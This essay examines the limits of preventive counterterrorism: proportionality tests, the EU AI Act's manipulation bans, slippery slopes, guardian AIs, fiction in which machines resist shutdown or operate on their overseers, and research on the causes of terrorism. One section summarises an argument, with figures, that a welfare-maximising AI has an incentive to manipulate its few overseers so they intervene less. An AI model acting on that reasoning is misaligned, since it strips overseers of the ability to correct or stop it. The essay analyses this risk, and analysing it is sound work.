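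That may make the sect's leaders partly responsible for a bombing, but it doesn't entitle the state to indoctrinate the man a second time. Everyone's beliefs come partly from upbringing and company, so if an outside cause were enough to disqualify a choice, nobody's choices would be protected. A better test is whether he can still consider reasons against his beliefs. If he can, officials should reason with him, though they may need to get him away from people who keep him from hearing anything else. If he can't, because of delusions for example, the strict rules for compulsory psychiatric treatment are a safer guide than his opinions.

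In 1984, Spanish police handed members of a sect in Barcelona over to their families, who held them in a hotel for about ten days while specialists tried to "deprogramme" them. The European Court of Human Rights decided in *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999) that Spain had violated the members' right to liberty. It did not rule on whether the attempt to change their beliefs was itself a violation.

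### The deaths that this would allow

The most serious objection is that innocent people will die because the state refused to do something that would have saved them. In the earlier example, teachers flagged 1 per cent of pupils, a group of 100,000 that included about 170 of the 1,000 would-be bombers. If a compulsory programme removed the wish to attack from all 170, it might prevent three or four of the 20 attacks expected each year, saving about 70 lives at 20 deaths per attack. It would also coerce more than 99,800 people who would never have attacked anyone.

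A defender of the line can reply that states already accept some preventable deaths for the sake of freedom. Courts release suspects when the evidence is too weak, and some of them go on to kill. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court held that police must take reasonable steps against a real and immediate threat to a particular person's life, but only within their powers and with respect for other people's rights. It is also unclear how many lives coercion would save. Shaheed notes that research has not established whether deradicalization and re-education programmes can change people's thoughts. But this part of the reply would fail if someone developed a method that worked.

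The reply is weakest when the number of deaths is enormous. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who regarded rights as constraints on what anyone may do for the general good, left open in 1974 whether rights could be violated to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". Many people would accept violating them to prevent a hundred million deaths. They would then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a hundred thousand deaths, or to 70.

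Even so, the exception would cover less than it first appears. When a single attacker could cause the catastrophe, a method would have to work on practically all potential attackers to prevent it, and nobody has such a method.

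## The case for weighing each preventive measure

A line drawn at a person's own choice rules out some methods whatever they would achieve. Courts treat most rights more flexibly. They let a government limit a right if it can justify that particular limit, and many of them judge the justification by *proportionality*, a test with four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the government is pursuing something important enough to justify limiting a right.
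2. Suitability: the measure helps to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: no other measure would work as well and limit the right less.
4. Balance: the benefit is worth the loss of rights.

If every preventive measure has to pass the same test, whether it is a chemical licence, a school lesson or an arrest, nobody needs to decide in advance how far upstream prevention may go.

### What the courts ask

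The best-known version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police in Ontario had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Canadian law required anyone caught with a narcotic to prove that they did not intend to sell it. The Court agreed that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting rights. But it found no rational connection between having a small amount of a drug and intending to sell it, so the rule failed on suitability.

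Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits limits on rights only if they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", so the government has to prove that a limit is justified. A court will strike down a law that fails any step of the test for justification, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies explains in *Oakes Test* (2019).

The Court loosened the necessity step later in 1986, in a case about Sunday shopping. According to Simon Fraser University, it began to allow legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding them to a precise line. The Charter also lets legislatures override many rights, and Dumais (2026) argues from the Charter's drafting history that too rigid a test would drive governments to use that power too often.

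The European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on privacy, expression and assembly if they have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights gives states some latitude in judging what is necessary, but less when a measure covers everybody. In 2008 it ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people suspected but not convicted of crimes, including a boy arrested at eleven and later acquitted. The Court accepted that the database helped to prevent crime, but objected that the police kept the records indefinitely, whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the suspected offence.

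American courts apply a related rule called *least restrictive means*, under which a government must choose the measure that limits rights least among those that work equally well. They apply it only to some rights, such as when a law restricts speech because of its content. The US Supreme Court used an early version in a 1960 case about an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organization they had belonged to in the past five years. The Court agreed that the state could check whether teachers were fit to teach, but held that the state could do so with narrower questions.

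American judges usually don't weigh a law's benefits against its harms as a separate step. They uphold the law if the government's interest is compelling and no less restrictive measure would work. They can also defer to the government on terrorism. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully, largely because it accepted the government's view that any help could free resources for violence.

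### Alexy's arithmetic

The balancing step is the most controversial. In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Robert Alexy describes two objections from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One is that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force. The other is that it replaces the question of whether a decision is right with the question of whether it is reasonable enough.

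Alexy, a German legal philosopher, replies that balancing has a rational structure. Under his Law of Balancing, the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Judges can often apply this fairly easily. For example, making cigarette companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their freedom to trade, and the health reasons for it are serious. Under a second law, the more serious the interference, the more certain the factual premises behind it must be.

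Alexy also put this into a formula. In a simplified form, with both principles equally important in the abstract, it is

weight of the case for a measure = (*B* × *R*) / (*L* × *Q*),

where *B* is the importance of the benefit, *L* is the loss of rights, and *R* and *Q* are the reliability of the evidence for each. He grades *B* and *L* as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and the evidence as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). Above 1, the measure passes. Below 1, it fails. At exactly 1, the legislature may decide.

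Even with the numbers, someone still has to judge whether a loss is light or serious, as Alexy accepts in *Balancing and Subsumption*. Balancing also faces an objection opposite to Habermas's. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports that Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former German constitutional judge, objected that balancing gives courts too much control over decisions that belong to parliaments.

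### Three measures against the same bombers

In the invented country, bombers kill 400 people a year in 20 attacks, and the government is considering three measures. The first would require buyers of a common garden chemical to have a licence. The second would require teachers to report every pupil who expresses sympathy for the bombers' ideology. Under the third, officials would secretly pay popular local figures to change the beliefs of the community where most bombers grow up.

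All three measures have a legitimate aim if the government can show that the threat is real and that its purpose is to prevent bombings. That purpose needs checking for the secret campaign, which could also make the community less critical of the government. The campaign also needs a basis in law. A public statute could authorize secret campaigns in general, much as statutes authorize secret surveillance, but people could not go to court over a campaign they did not know was targeting them, so a judge might never apply the other steps.

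To show that each measure is suitable, the government needs evidence that it prevents attacks. Suppose court records show that 12 of the 20 successful bombs contain the chemical and that licensing would block 6 of those 12. If half the blocked bombers switch to another method that does half as much harm, licensing prevents as much harm as 4.5 attacks would cause, or about 90 deaths a year.

Reporting is much weaker. Suppose teachers again pick out 100,000 pupils, including 170 of the 1,000 future bombers, and the follow-up changes the minds of a tenth of the 170. That leaves 17 fewer would-be bombers and saves about 7 lives a year. But if being reported turned just one in every 5,900 of the wrongly reported pupils into a would-be bomber, the benefit would disappear. A court that asks only whether a measure might help would uphold the reporting duty, while one that wants proof would need a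 trial large enough to detect a very rare backlash.

To justify the secret campaign, officials would have to show that the beliefs lead to attacks and that the campaign would change those beliefs. They would also have to estimate what would happen if a newspaper found out.

At the necessity step, the government has to show that it looked for gentler alternatives. In 1995 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising partly because the government had studied other options and would not disclose the results. A licence for the garden chemical would probably pass, but a complete ban would not if licensing worked as well. The closest alternative to the reporting duty is reporting only pupils who threaten violence or prepare for it. If this produced 1,000 reports and still found 100 of the 170, it would achieve about 59 per cent of the benefit with 1 per cent of the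 reports. But it would not work as well as the broader duty, so a literal reading of the necessity step would allow the broader duty. Canada's looser wording could support either result, and German courts would normally leave the trade-off to the final step.

If an open campaign would work as well as a secret one, the secrecy is unnecessary and the secret campaign fails the test of necessity. If the campaign works only because people don't know who is behind it, the secret version passes, but its reliance on their ignorance is also what makes it objectionable.

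Applying Alexy's grades to the last step, and treating the loss of rights as certain in each case, gives these results:

| Measure | Loss of rights | Benefit | Evidence of benefit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the chemical | 1 | 4 | ½ | 2 |
| Reporting pupils' views | 2 | 4 | ¼ | ½ |
| Secret campaign | 4 | 4 | ¼ | ¼ |

Only the licence passes, which seems right. But the result for the reporting duty depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If they were 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 4, its weight would be 2.5 and it would pass. Alexy has reasons for using a scale that rises steeply, but they do not establish that the grades should be 1, 2 and 4.

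The secret campaign fails mainly because the evidence is poor. If the evidence were certain, the campaign's weight would be exactly 1, and the legislature could choose it. Proportionality therefore gives people less protection from covert influence as the methods of influence improve.

### Whose liberty, and whose security?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticized the image of balancing liberty against security in a 2003 article, *Security and Liberty*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Often a minority loses most of the liberty and the majority gets most of the security, although politicians who say that "we" must give up some liberty for security make it sound as if everyone gives up a little and gets something in return. In the example, the 99,830 wrongly reported pupils bear nearly all the burden of the reporting duty.

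In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that Britain's policy of detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial was disproportionate and discriminatory. The policy did not apply to British suspects who posed a similar threat. If Britain could manage the danger from them in some other way, it was hard to see why it needed to detain the foreign suspects.

Waldron also pointed out that weakening protections against the state makes people less secure in one respect, because the state can hurt them too. He suspected that many measures are popular because they look like action, and he wanted governments to show that giving up a liberty would make people safer, and by how much. These points are compatible with proportionality, since a careful court can consider all of them. But a court can miss a lot if it weighs liberty against security without asking whose liberty and whose security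 are at stake.

### When the feared loss is extinction

Very large stakes cause more trouble. A measure with one chance in ten million of preventing human extinction saves 800 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. That is twice as many as bombers kill each year in the invented country. So for someone who adds up expected lives, if ending all bombing for a year would justify a measure, this tiny chance would justify it too. Such a chance is easy to claim because nobody can measure a probability that small.

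The least-restrictive-means test offers little help in deciding whether a preventive measure is justified. Preventing extinction is plainly a compelling interest, so any measure, however restrictive, passes the test if nothing else would remove the last one-in-ten-million risk of extinction.

Alexy's scale avoids the problem by capping grades at 4, whether twenty people die or everyone does. Even certain extinction therefore only ties with a serious and certain loss of rights, which few people would accept. If the grade instead doubled with each tenfold increase in deaths, starting from 4 for a bombing that kills twenty, extinction would score about 1,550. Even with the weakest grade of evidence, it would then outweigh a serious loss of rights by nearly a hundred to one.

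One reply is to require evidence of a specific danger before any balancing begins. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched university and residents' records for young men with links to Muslim countries, hoping to find terrorist "sleepers". In North Rhine-Westphalia alone they gathered data on about 5 million people and found no sleepers. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a general threat of terrorism did not justify such a search. It accepted that a graver harm can justify a search at a lower probability, but said that a sufficient probability is always required, however grave the harm. Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* uses this case to examine whether Alexy's formula can make such decisions rational.

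This requirement deals well with invented or exaggerated dangers. It works less well if a real danger arrives with only hours of warning, as in Bostrom's case of the blogger who turns a laboratory result into a weapon. By the time anyone could prove a specific danger, it might be too late to act.

Another reply is that some rights have an absolute core, a view that *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* discusses as an alternative to balancing. The European Court of Human Rights will not let a state deport a man to a country where he faces a real risk of torture, however dangerous he is. In 2006, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects. But it left open whether people might have to sacrifice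 themselves when an attack aims to destroy the whole political community, a case close to the catastrophes considered here.

Freedom of thought is an obvious candidate for such a core, since human-rights law already treats it as absolute. But anyone who adds it has accepted a fixed line, and proportionality then applies only to measures that don't cross that line.

### Why covert persuasion can look gentle

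The necessity step ranks measures by how much they restrict people. Prison takes away someone's home, job and company for years, while a secret message that changes their mind takes away nothing they would notice and leaves them free to go wherever they like. An official who measures restriction by what people can no longer do, or by how much they complain, will rank the message as less restrictive and will have to use it if it works as well as prison.

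A defender of proportionality would call this ranking a mistake, because covert influence damages a person's ability to decide for himself. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on a theory about what matters in a person, which the test cannot supply. The number of people affected also matters. An arrest affects one suspect, while a campaign may reach a town of 50,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. A court that considers only one resident's complaint could easily miss how many others were affected.

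### Small steps

A government can also win approval step by step for measures that courts would reject if it proposed them all at once. Suppose that ten security laws each remove a tenth of people's remaining privacy, and courts uphold each one because a tenth is a modest loss. After the tenth law, only 35 per cent of the original privacy remains. No court approved the total loss of 65 per cent, because each compared the new law with the situation just before it.

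The remedy is to assess the combined effect of all the measures. In 2005 the German constitutional court warned that several forms of surveillance, each acceptable alone, can together violate a suspect's rights, and it told prosecutors to keep track of all of them. After a 2010 ruling on telephone records, the lawyer Alexander Roßnagel proposed an overall account of the surveillance of the whole population. The German coalition that took office in 2021 promised to produce one. The main difficulty is finding a common unit for measuring cameras, databases and wiretaps, and a unit that also covered attempts to influence beliefs would be even harder to find.

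Expiry dates address the same problem by making legislators vote again, but their record is poor. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and some of the rest lapsed in 2020. When legislators vote on renewal alone, they mostly consider whether they would be blamed for the next attack, so an expiry date would work better if the power ended unless an independent evaluation found that it had prevented something.

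### The EU's limits on AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act combines outright bans with a proportionality test. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of its rules on manipulation and crime prediction unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendments added bans on AI systems for making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

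The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) point out that a system can learn such techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback.

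The condition about harm leaves a large gap. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves. The same reasoning could exempt a chatbot that secretly steered people away from bombing, and the justification would be stronger. One could argue that losing control over one's own beliefs is a significant harm, but the smoking example makes that argument harder to sustain. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply.

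Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime *solely* from profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the guidelines, using other information takes a system outside the ban only if that information is real, substantial and meaningful, so adding a token fact to a profile is not enough. A tool that rates children's risk of future violence based on who their siblings and friends are is probably illegal under the same guidelines. In the invented country, the ban would very likely cover software that scored pupils by family background, but not a teacher who reported a pupil's opinion without using AI.

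The law sets out a proportionality test for live facial recognition in public places. Police may use it only where strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as preventing a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance and confine it to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if they don't get it.

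The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. The guidelines, following the EU's Court of Justice, take national security to include preventing terrorism. The Act would apply if the police ran the secret campaign with AI, but probably not if an intelligence service did. The exemption covers much of the activity that raises the question of where prevention should stop.

Enforcement has barely begun. The original bans took effect in February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a 2026 review that the rules for enforcing them would apply only from August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their regulators. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had finished its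 first inspections for banned practices. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice has the final say on how much the harm condition excuses.

### A proportionality test for a guardian AI

Bostrom and Nielsen both discuss what a system for preventing catastrophes should be able to do, but neither makes the four steps of the proportionality test a rule for that system. *Law-Following AI*, a related 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, especially when the agents work for governments. An agent that obeyed constitutional law would have to apply proportionality wherever the constitution requires it, but that is not a test designed for a guardian AI. The rules on live facial recognition are a more concrete model because they list permitted purposes, set time limits and require outside approval.

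The model depends on a judge who can check the evidence. A guardian AI might know far more about the threat than the judge does, and it would probably also supply the list of alternatives. If the AI were extremely good at persuasion, it could truthfully report in case after case that changing a few minds would prevent an attack with no arrests and no force. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether to treat secretly changing someone's mind as a smaller restriction than arresting them, or to forbid it entirely.

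## The case that no limit will hold, in theory and in fiction

A fixed line around people's choices or a proportionality test works only if the body doing the preventing keeps to it, and pessimists think it won't. Suppose the invented country sets up an agency to prevent bombings and forbids it to influence what anyone believes. Attacks fall from 20 a year to 8. An inquiry follows each remaining attack, and some find that officials knew about the bomber's beliefs but had to leave them alone. Every bombing counts against the agency, but it gets no credit for the opinions it left alone, because nobody counts those. Pessimists expect a body judged only by the harm it prevents to come to see the limit itself as a cause of harm and to ask for one exception after another.

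Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification. A slippery slope therefore involves arguments as well as actions. If "this will save lives" justified the first exception, an agency can use the same argument for the second.

### How one step makes the next more likely

The pessimists' claim is vague about how this happens. The American law professor Eugene Volokh tried to be more exact in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses the term for any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. A clear line between the two decisions doesn't remove the risk, because other people may not draw the line there.

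In one of his examples, the limit holds. Thirty per cent of voters want no street cameras, 40 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 30 per cent want cameras with it. If nobody's views change, and both smaller groups prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme, the middle group can safely vote with one side to put up the cameras and with the other to keep out face recognition.

Costs can upset this. In another of Volokh's examples, 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want plain ones and 60 per cent want face recognition, but three in ten people in each of the last two groups think cameras are too expensive. A proposal for the full system fails with 42 per cent, while one for plain cameras passes with 56 per cent. A few years later, with the main expense already paid, 60 per cent vote to add face recognition. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance,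 but the people who wanted only plain cameras now have the result they like least, which their own votes for plain cameras made possible.

Other mechanisms do change minds. People often take the existing law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers someone dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both sides argued about how closely it resembled the telephone case, and few people asked whether the telephone decision had been right. A first step can also make the next one look moderate. In one experiment, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but when an expensive model was added, they preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

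Small changes also escape notice, so ten modest security laws could together remove most of a population's privacy. Volokh adds that voters have little time for minor proposals and that reporters would rather cover the first step in a series than the seventh. The staff and beneficiaries of a new programme also lobby for its growth, and each victory makes the movement behind it look stronger to legislators.

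Volokh's "erroneous evaluation" is the mechanism closest to the pessimists' argument. People may judge a measure by a standard that counts its benefits but not its costs, or let its proponents judge it for them. If crime falls because the population is ageing, a new crime law may get the credit, and its supporters will then ask for a stricter one.

Volokh does not conclude that limits always fail. He thinks the risk of a first step is often worth taking, and that a firm constitutional right can make a modest measure safer, because people who accept the measure have less reason to fear the next one. Limits sometimes become stricter, too. After the European Court's 2008 ruling on Britain's DNA database, Parliament changed the law and the authorities deleted more than a million profiles. This case refutes the claim that *no* limit will hold. A pessimist could fairly reply that the limit was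 imposed by a court, which nobody judges by the crime rate, and not by the police themselves.

### Which of these would affect a machine

A guardian AI with a fixed goal would not care about seeming moderate or backing the winning side, so political momentum and lobbying would work only through human politics. They could still affect the government that owned the system, especially once ministries and police forces depended on it.

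Whether a machine's attitude would change depends on its design. A machine with a fixed goal would not infer from one permission that the next step must be acceptable. But a system that learned its limits from its overseers' past decisions might, since it would learn from each exception they approved. The people who approve a system's updates are more likely than the software to lose track of small changes, because software can compare every new measure with the original situation as easily as with last week's.

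Falling costs would affect a machine at least as much as a legislature. Messages collected to find bomb-makers also show who is angry and what might calm them down, so influencing those people becomes cheaper even if the goal stays the same. Erroneous evaluation is probably the more serious problem. If a system's score counts attacks but leaves out resentment and lost privacy, any expansion that prevents one more attack improves the score. A machine might also pursue a bad target all the way, which human officials are often too busy or too embarrassed to do.

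Volokh's remedies for these two mechanisms carry over fairly well to a guardian AI. A government can deliberately make the next step expensive, for example by buying cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. The equivalent for a guardian AI might be to delete anything it learns about people's beliefs. People who fear the next step can also insist on a sound method of evaluation before they agree to the first, while their agreement is still needed.

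### Stories in which the limit gives way

Real mandates have widened, for instance in counter-extremism programmes and in Xinjiang, but in such cases several things usually go wrong at once. A fiction writer can change one thing and keep the rest simple.

In Sheckley's 1953 story *Watchbird*, the definition of the harm changes. Flying machines called watchbirds detect the brain waves and gland activity of people about to commit murder and stun them. Some killers give no such signs, so the watchbirds would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add circuits that let them learn new ways to recognize murder, starting from a definition of it as violence by one living organism that stops the functions of another. The watchbirds soon stop slaughterhouse workers from killing cattle, executioners from killing a condemned prisoner and a surgeon from operating on a patient,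 who dies. When engineers switch some of the watchbirds off, the rest classify themselves as living organisms and refuse to return for repair.

The birds also make Volokh's error of evaluation. The number of murders has soared by their widened definition, so they conclude that stunning has failed and begin to kill. The manufacturers respond by building armoured Hawks, again without restrictions, to hunt the birds. At the end, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

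This is a poor example of prevention moving upstream, though, because the birds never try to change what anybody wants and always act at the last moment. The limit on *where* they may act always holds, but the list of forbidden acts grows until farmers cannot harvest grain.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to prevent harm end up altering people's minds. After his discoveries are used in a devastating war, an inventor called Sledge builds robots with the order "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over driving, cooking and anything else that might cause an injury. People with nothing left to do become miserable, and the robots treat misery as another harm. They drug the unhappy and, if that fails, operate on their brains. When Sledge tries to destroy the robots, they operate on him too, and he wakes up contented and no longer believes that he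 invented them. The story ends this way only because the robots count unhappiness as harm and put guarding people ahead of obeying them. An order that ruled out treatment without consent would block the surgery but still leave people bored.

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), an astronaut comes back after more than a century of Earth time to a society that treats all children to remove their capacity for violence. Killing has become almost unthinkable, but so has taking serious risks, and people have lost interest in exploring space. Lem criticizes the premise that those who shape motives can predict the result. He was later dissatisfied with the book, because a treatment that stopped people from deliberately harming each other would not stop the unintended harm that societies cause. Bostrom's scheme has the same gap, because changing preferences does nothing to prevent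 a catastrophe that nobody wants.

The machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are much gentler. Four of them run the world economy. When small errors appear in their work, the head of the world government suspects sabotage by a movement opposed to the Machines and wants to outlaw the movement. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him this is unnecessary because the Machines arranged the errors themselves to make certain opponents lose their positions. Anyone who might destroy the Machines threatens the people who depend on them. The Machines do as little harm as possible, and Calvin approves. A guardian AI could also remove opponents from their positions while leaving nearly everybody alone.

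In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer that nobody can reach or switch off, so that neither an enemy nor a frightened official can interfere. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments later cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until it is restored, and then take over government together. While Colossus controls the weapons, it doesn't need to persuade anyone, so a ban on changing people's minds would have made no difference.

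### Stories in which the limit holds

In the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a visitor called Klaatu explains that his civilization and its neighbours have given robots irrevocable power to act against aggression. The robots ignore motives, and everyone is otherwise free to live as they like. We have only Klaatu's word that this works, though it may be easier to define an attack by one planet on another than to define murder. The robots are supposed to act at the first sign of violence, which somebody has to define, and the penalty is the destruction of the whole planet, including everyone on it who opposed the attack. Klaatu also warns the Earth before it has attacked anyone, because its people have atomic weapons and are developing rockets.

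Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, make the bargain look much better. Very capable AIs called Minds run a rich society with almost no laws. Someone who commits a murder gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them and stops them from doing it again. This is means denial for one person who has already killed. The Minds can read people's thoughts, but they regard doing so without permission as shameful. In *Excession* (1996), other ships shun a ship that reads minds this way, even though it is looking for people guilty of genocide.

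That limit is a convention among the Minds, and no human could enforce it. The Culture is also less restrained about influencing people by other means. In *The Player of Games* (1988), its agents manipulate one of its own citizens, a champion game-player, into helping to bring down a cruel foreign empire. Many readers will feel that the empire deserved it, and people usually approve exceptions for reasons like this.

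### What a story can establish

A story can show that an order permits a certain reading. Sheckley's definition of murder covers surgery, so anyone who proposed it for a real machine would have to change it. A plot can therefore work like a counterexample in mathematics, even though the author made it up. Someone drafting instructions for a guardian AI, or for the "AI Nanny" that the researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed, could check them against each plot. If the order is to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone, they could check whether it specifies who defines a catastrophe, and whether a politician who wants to switch the system off counts as the cause of one.

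But a story cannot show that a real system would adopt the reading, or how likely that is, because the author decides what happens. Fiction also overrepresents failures, since a guardian that did its job without trouble would make a dull novel. The mistake Sheckley's birds make also looks less likely now than it did in 1953. They had little more than a definition to work from, whereas current language models can tell surgery from murder. A system could still understand what people meant and not do it, like Williamson's robots, which understand their owners' complaints but do not heed them.

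The stories also differ on what follows from irrevocable orders, the most important feature of several of them. Sledge, the builders of Colossus and Klaatu's people all made it impossible for anyone to change their machines' orders, because they did not trust human beings with that power. The first two cases end in disaster and the third in lasting peace. The writers chose these outcomes, so the stories are not evidence of whether irrevocable orders are wise.

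### An argument for Asimov's ending

A claim about what a real system would do needs a reason why it would behave that way. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026), a mathematician at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, tries to give one for something close to Asimov's plot. He cites Williamson and Asimov among the writers who imagined people keeping their formal authority while losing control. He remarks that Asimov's Machines bring this about by pursuing their own goal, but only because Asimov wrote the story that way.

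Clark considers a machine that really aims at human welfare, is certain of its goal, and sees no value in human correction. Suppose, using invented figures, that its overseers have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, and that stopping it would prevent 40 per cent of what it could achieve. Human control then reduces its expected achievement by 2 per cent. Killing everyone would defeat its goal, but making the overseers less likely to intervene might not reduce human welfare by much.

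Manipulating the overseers would reduce total welfare very little because there are so few of them. Clark assumes about 20,000, roughly the staff of the leading AI companies and their regulators, in a world of 8.1 billion people. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, the world's total would fall by only about 2.5 parts in a million. If it recovered a twentieth of that 2 per cent, after allowing for its drawbacks and the risk of getting caught, the gain would be about 400 times the loss. Clark admits to assuming that the most the machine could achieve is equal to the welfare of everyone alive. For a machine with a more modest task, the gain could be smaller than the loss.

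Clark claims that the machine has an incentive to manage its overseers, but doesn't predict that it will. The machine would have no reason to act on the incentive if the drawbacks of every available method outweighed the benefits, and the incentive weakens as the overseers become less likely to intervene. The calculation also changes if having a say in how one is governed is part of everyone's welfare, because manipulating the overseers then harms all 8.1 billion people instead of 20,000. If the machine expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make, it has a reason to keep them well informed and able to stop it.

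## What is known about the causes of terrorism and mass violence

Anyone who wants to prevent attacks by changing motives, whether a ministry or a guardian AI, has to know where the motives come from. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers have tested many explanations and found rather weak support for the idea that poverty causes terrorism. Many politicians saw poverty as an obvious cause after the attacks. Al Gore and other prominent Americans called for more aid and schooling to end terrorism, and in March 2002 President George W. Bush said that "we fight against poverty because hope is an answer to terror".

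### Poverty and schooling

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, compared 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994 with about 120,000 Lebanese people of similar ages. Details of the fighters came from Hezbollah's newspaper. About 28 per cent of the fighters had been poor, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had attended at least secondary school, compared with 38 per cent. The difference in poverty could be due to chance, partly because the newspaper gave enough information to judge poverty for only 50 of the fighters.

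Opinion polls showed a similar pattern. In December 2001, 74 per cent of unemployed Palestinians supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 87 per cent of merchants, farmers and professionals and 90 per cent of students. Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism resembles a violent form of political activity, and that people with some money and education are more likely to take part in politics of any kind.

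One weakness is that many of the Hezbollah fighters died attacking military posts, which not everyone would call terrorism. Another is that armed groups choose their attackers. A Hamas leader told the aid worker Nasra Hassan that so many young men asked to go on suicide missions that it was hard to select only a few. Suppose 800 poor people and 200 better-off people volunteer, and the group needs 50 bombers. If it prefers educated recruits and takes 40 of the 50 from the better-off volunteers, only 20 per cent of the bombers will be poor, although 80 per cent of the volunteers were. Poverty may therefore be an important reason for volunteering even when few bombers are poor. But a jobs programme that halved the number of poor volunteers would still leave the group 600 to choose from, and it would still send 50 bombers.

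The evidence that poverty contributes to civil war is better. In 2004 Edward Miguel and colleagues used rainfall to study African countries where most people farm, and found that conflict became more likely after dry years. Drought reduces incomes, but a rebellion cannot cause a drought, so the result can't be explained by conflict making people poorer. Antonio Ciccone disputed the finding in 2011, but the method addresses the problem of reverse causation, which most research on terrorism does not solve.

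### Political freedom and discrimination

Krueger and Malečková tested whether anger about poverty in their country might lead people who are not poor themselves to terrorism. They counted the international attacks that citizens of 148 countries carried out between 1997 and 2002. After accounting for civil liberties, they found no difference between poor and rich countries, although poor countries had seemed to produce more attacks before that adjustment. At similar levels of population and income, the countries with the most civil liberties produced about a fifth as many attacks as those with the fewest.

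Most terrorism is domestic. One database recorded 1,536 domestic attacks and 240 international ones in 2003. Abadie (2004), in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism*, therefore used a risk agency's ratings of total terrorist risk in 186 countries. Income was not significantly related to risk after adjustment for political rights, language divisions and geography, but political freedom was. Risk was lowest in free countries, highest in partly free ones, and somewhat lower than that in the harshest dictatorships. Abadie suggests that repression may suppress terrorism and that governments are often weak while a country is becoming a democracy. In Spain, deaths from terrorism rose sharply in the late 1970s, as the dictatorship ended, and then gradually fell.

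Terrorism can also make a country poorer, which would confuse the comparison. Abadie therefore used the share of a country that lies far from the sea, assuming it affects terrorism only by lowering income. The effect of income was still indistinguishable from zero. The test is fairly weak because distance from the sea predicted income poorly once the other factors were included, and it may affect terrorism in other ways, such as by making weapons harder to smuggle. The ratings were also forecasts by analysts, who may have had their own theories about dictatorship and terrorism.

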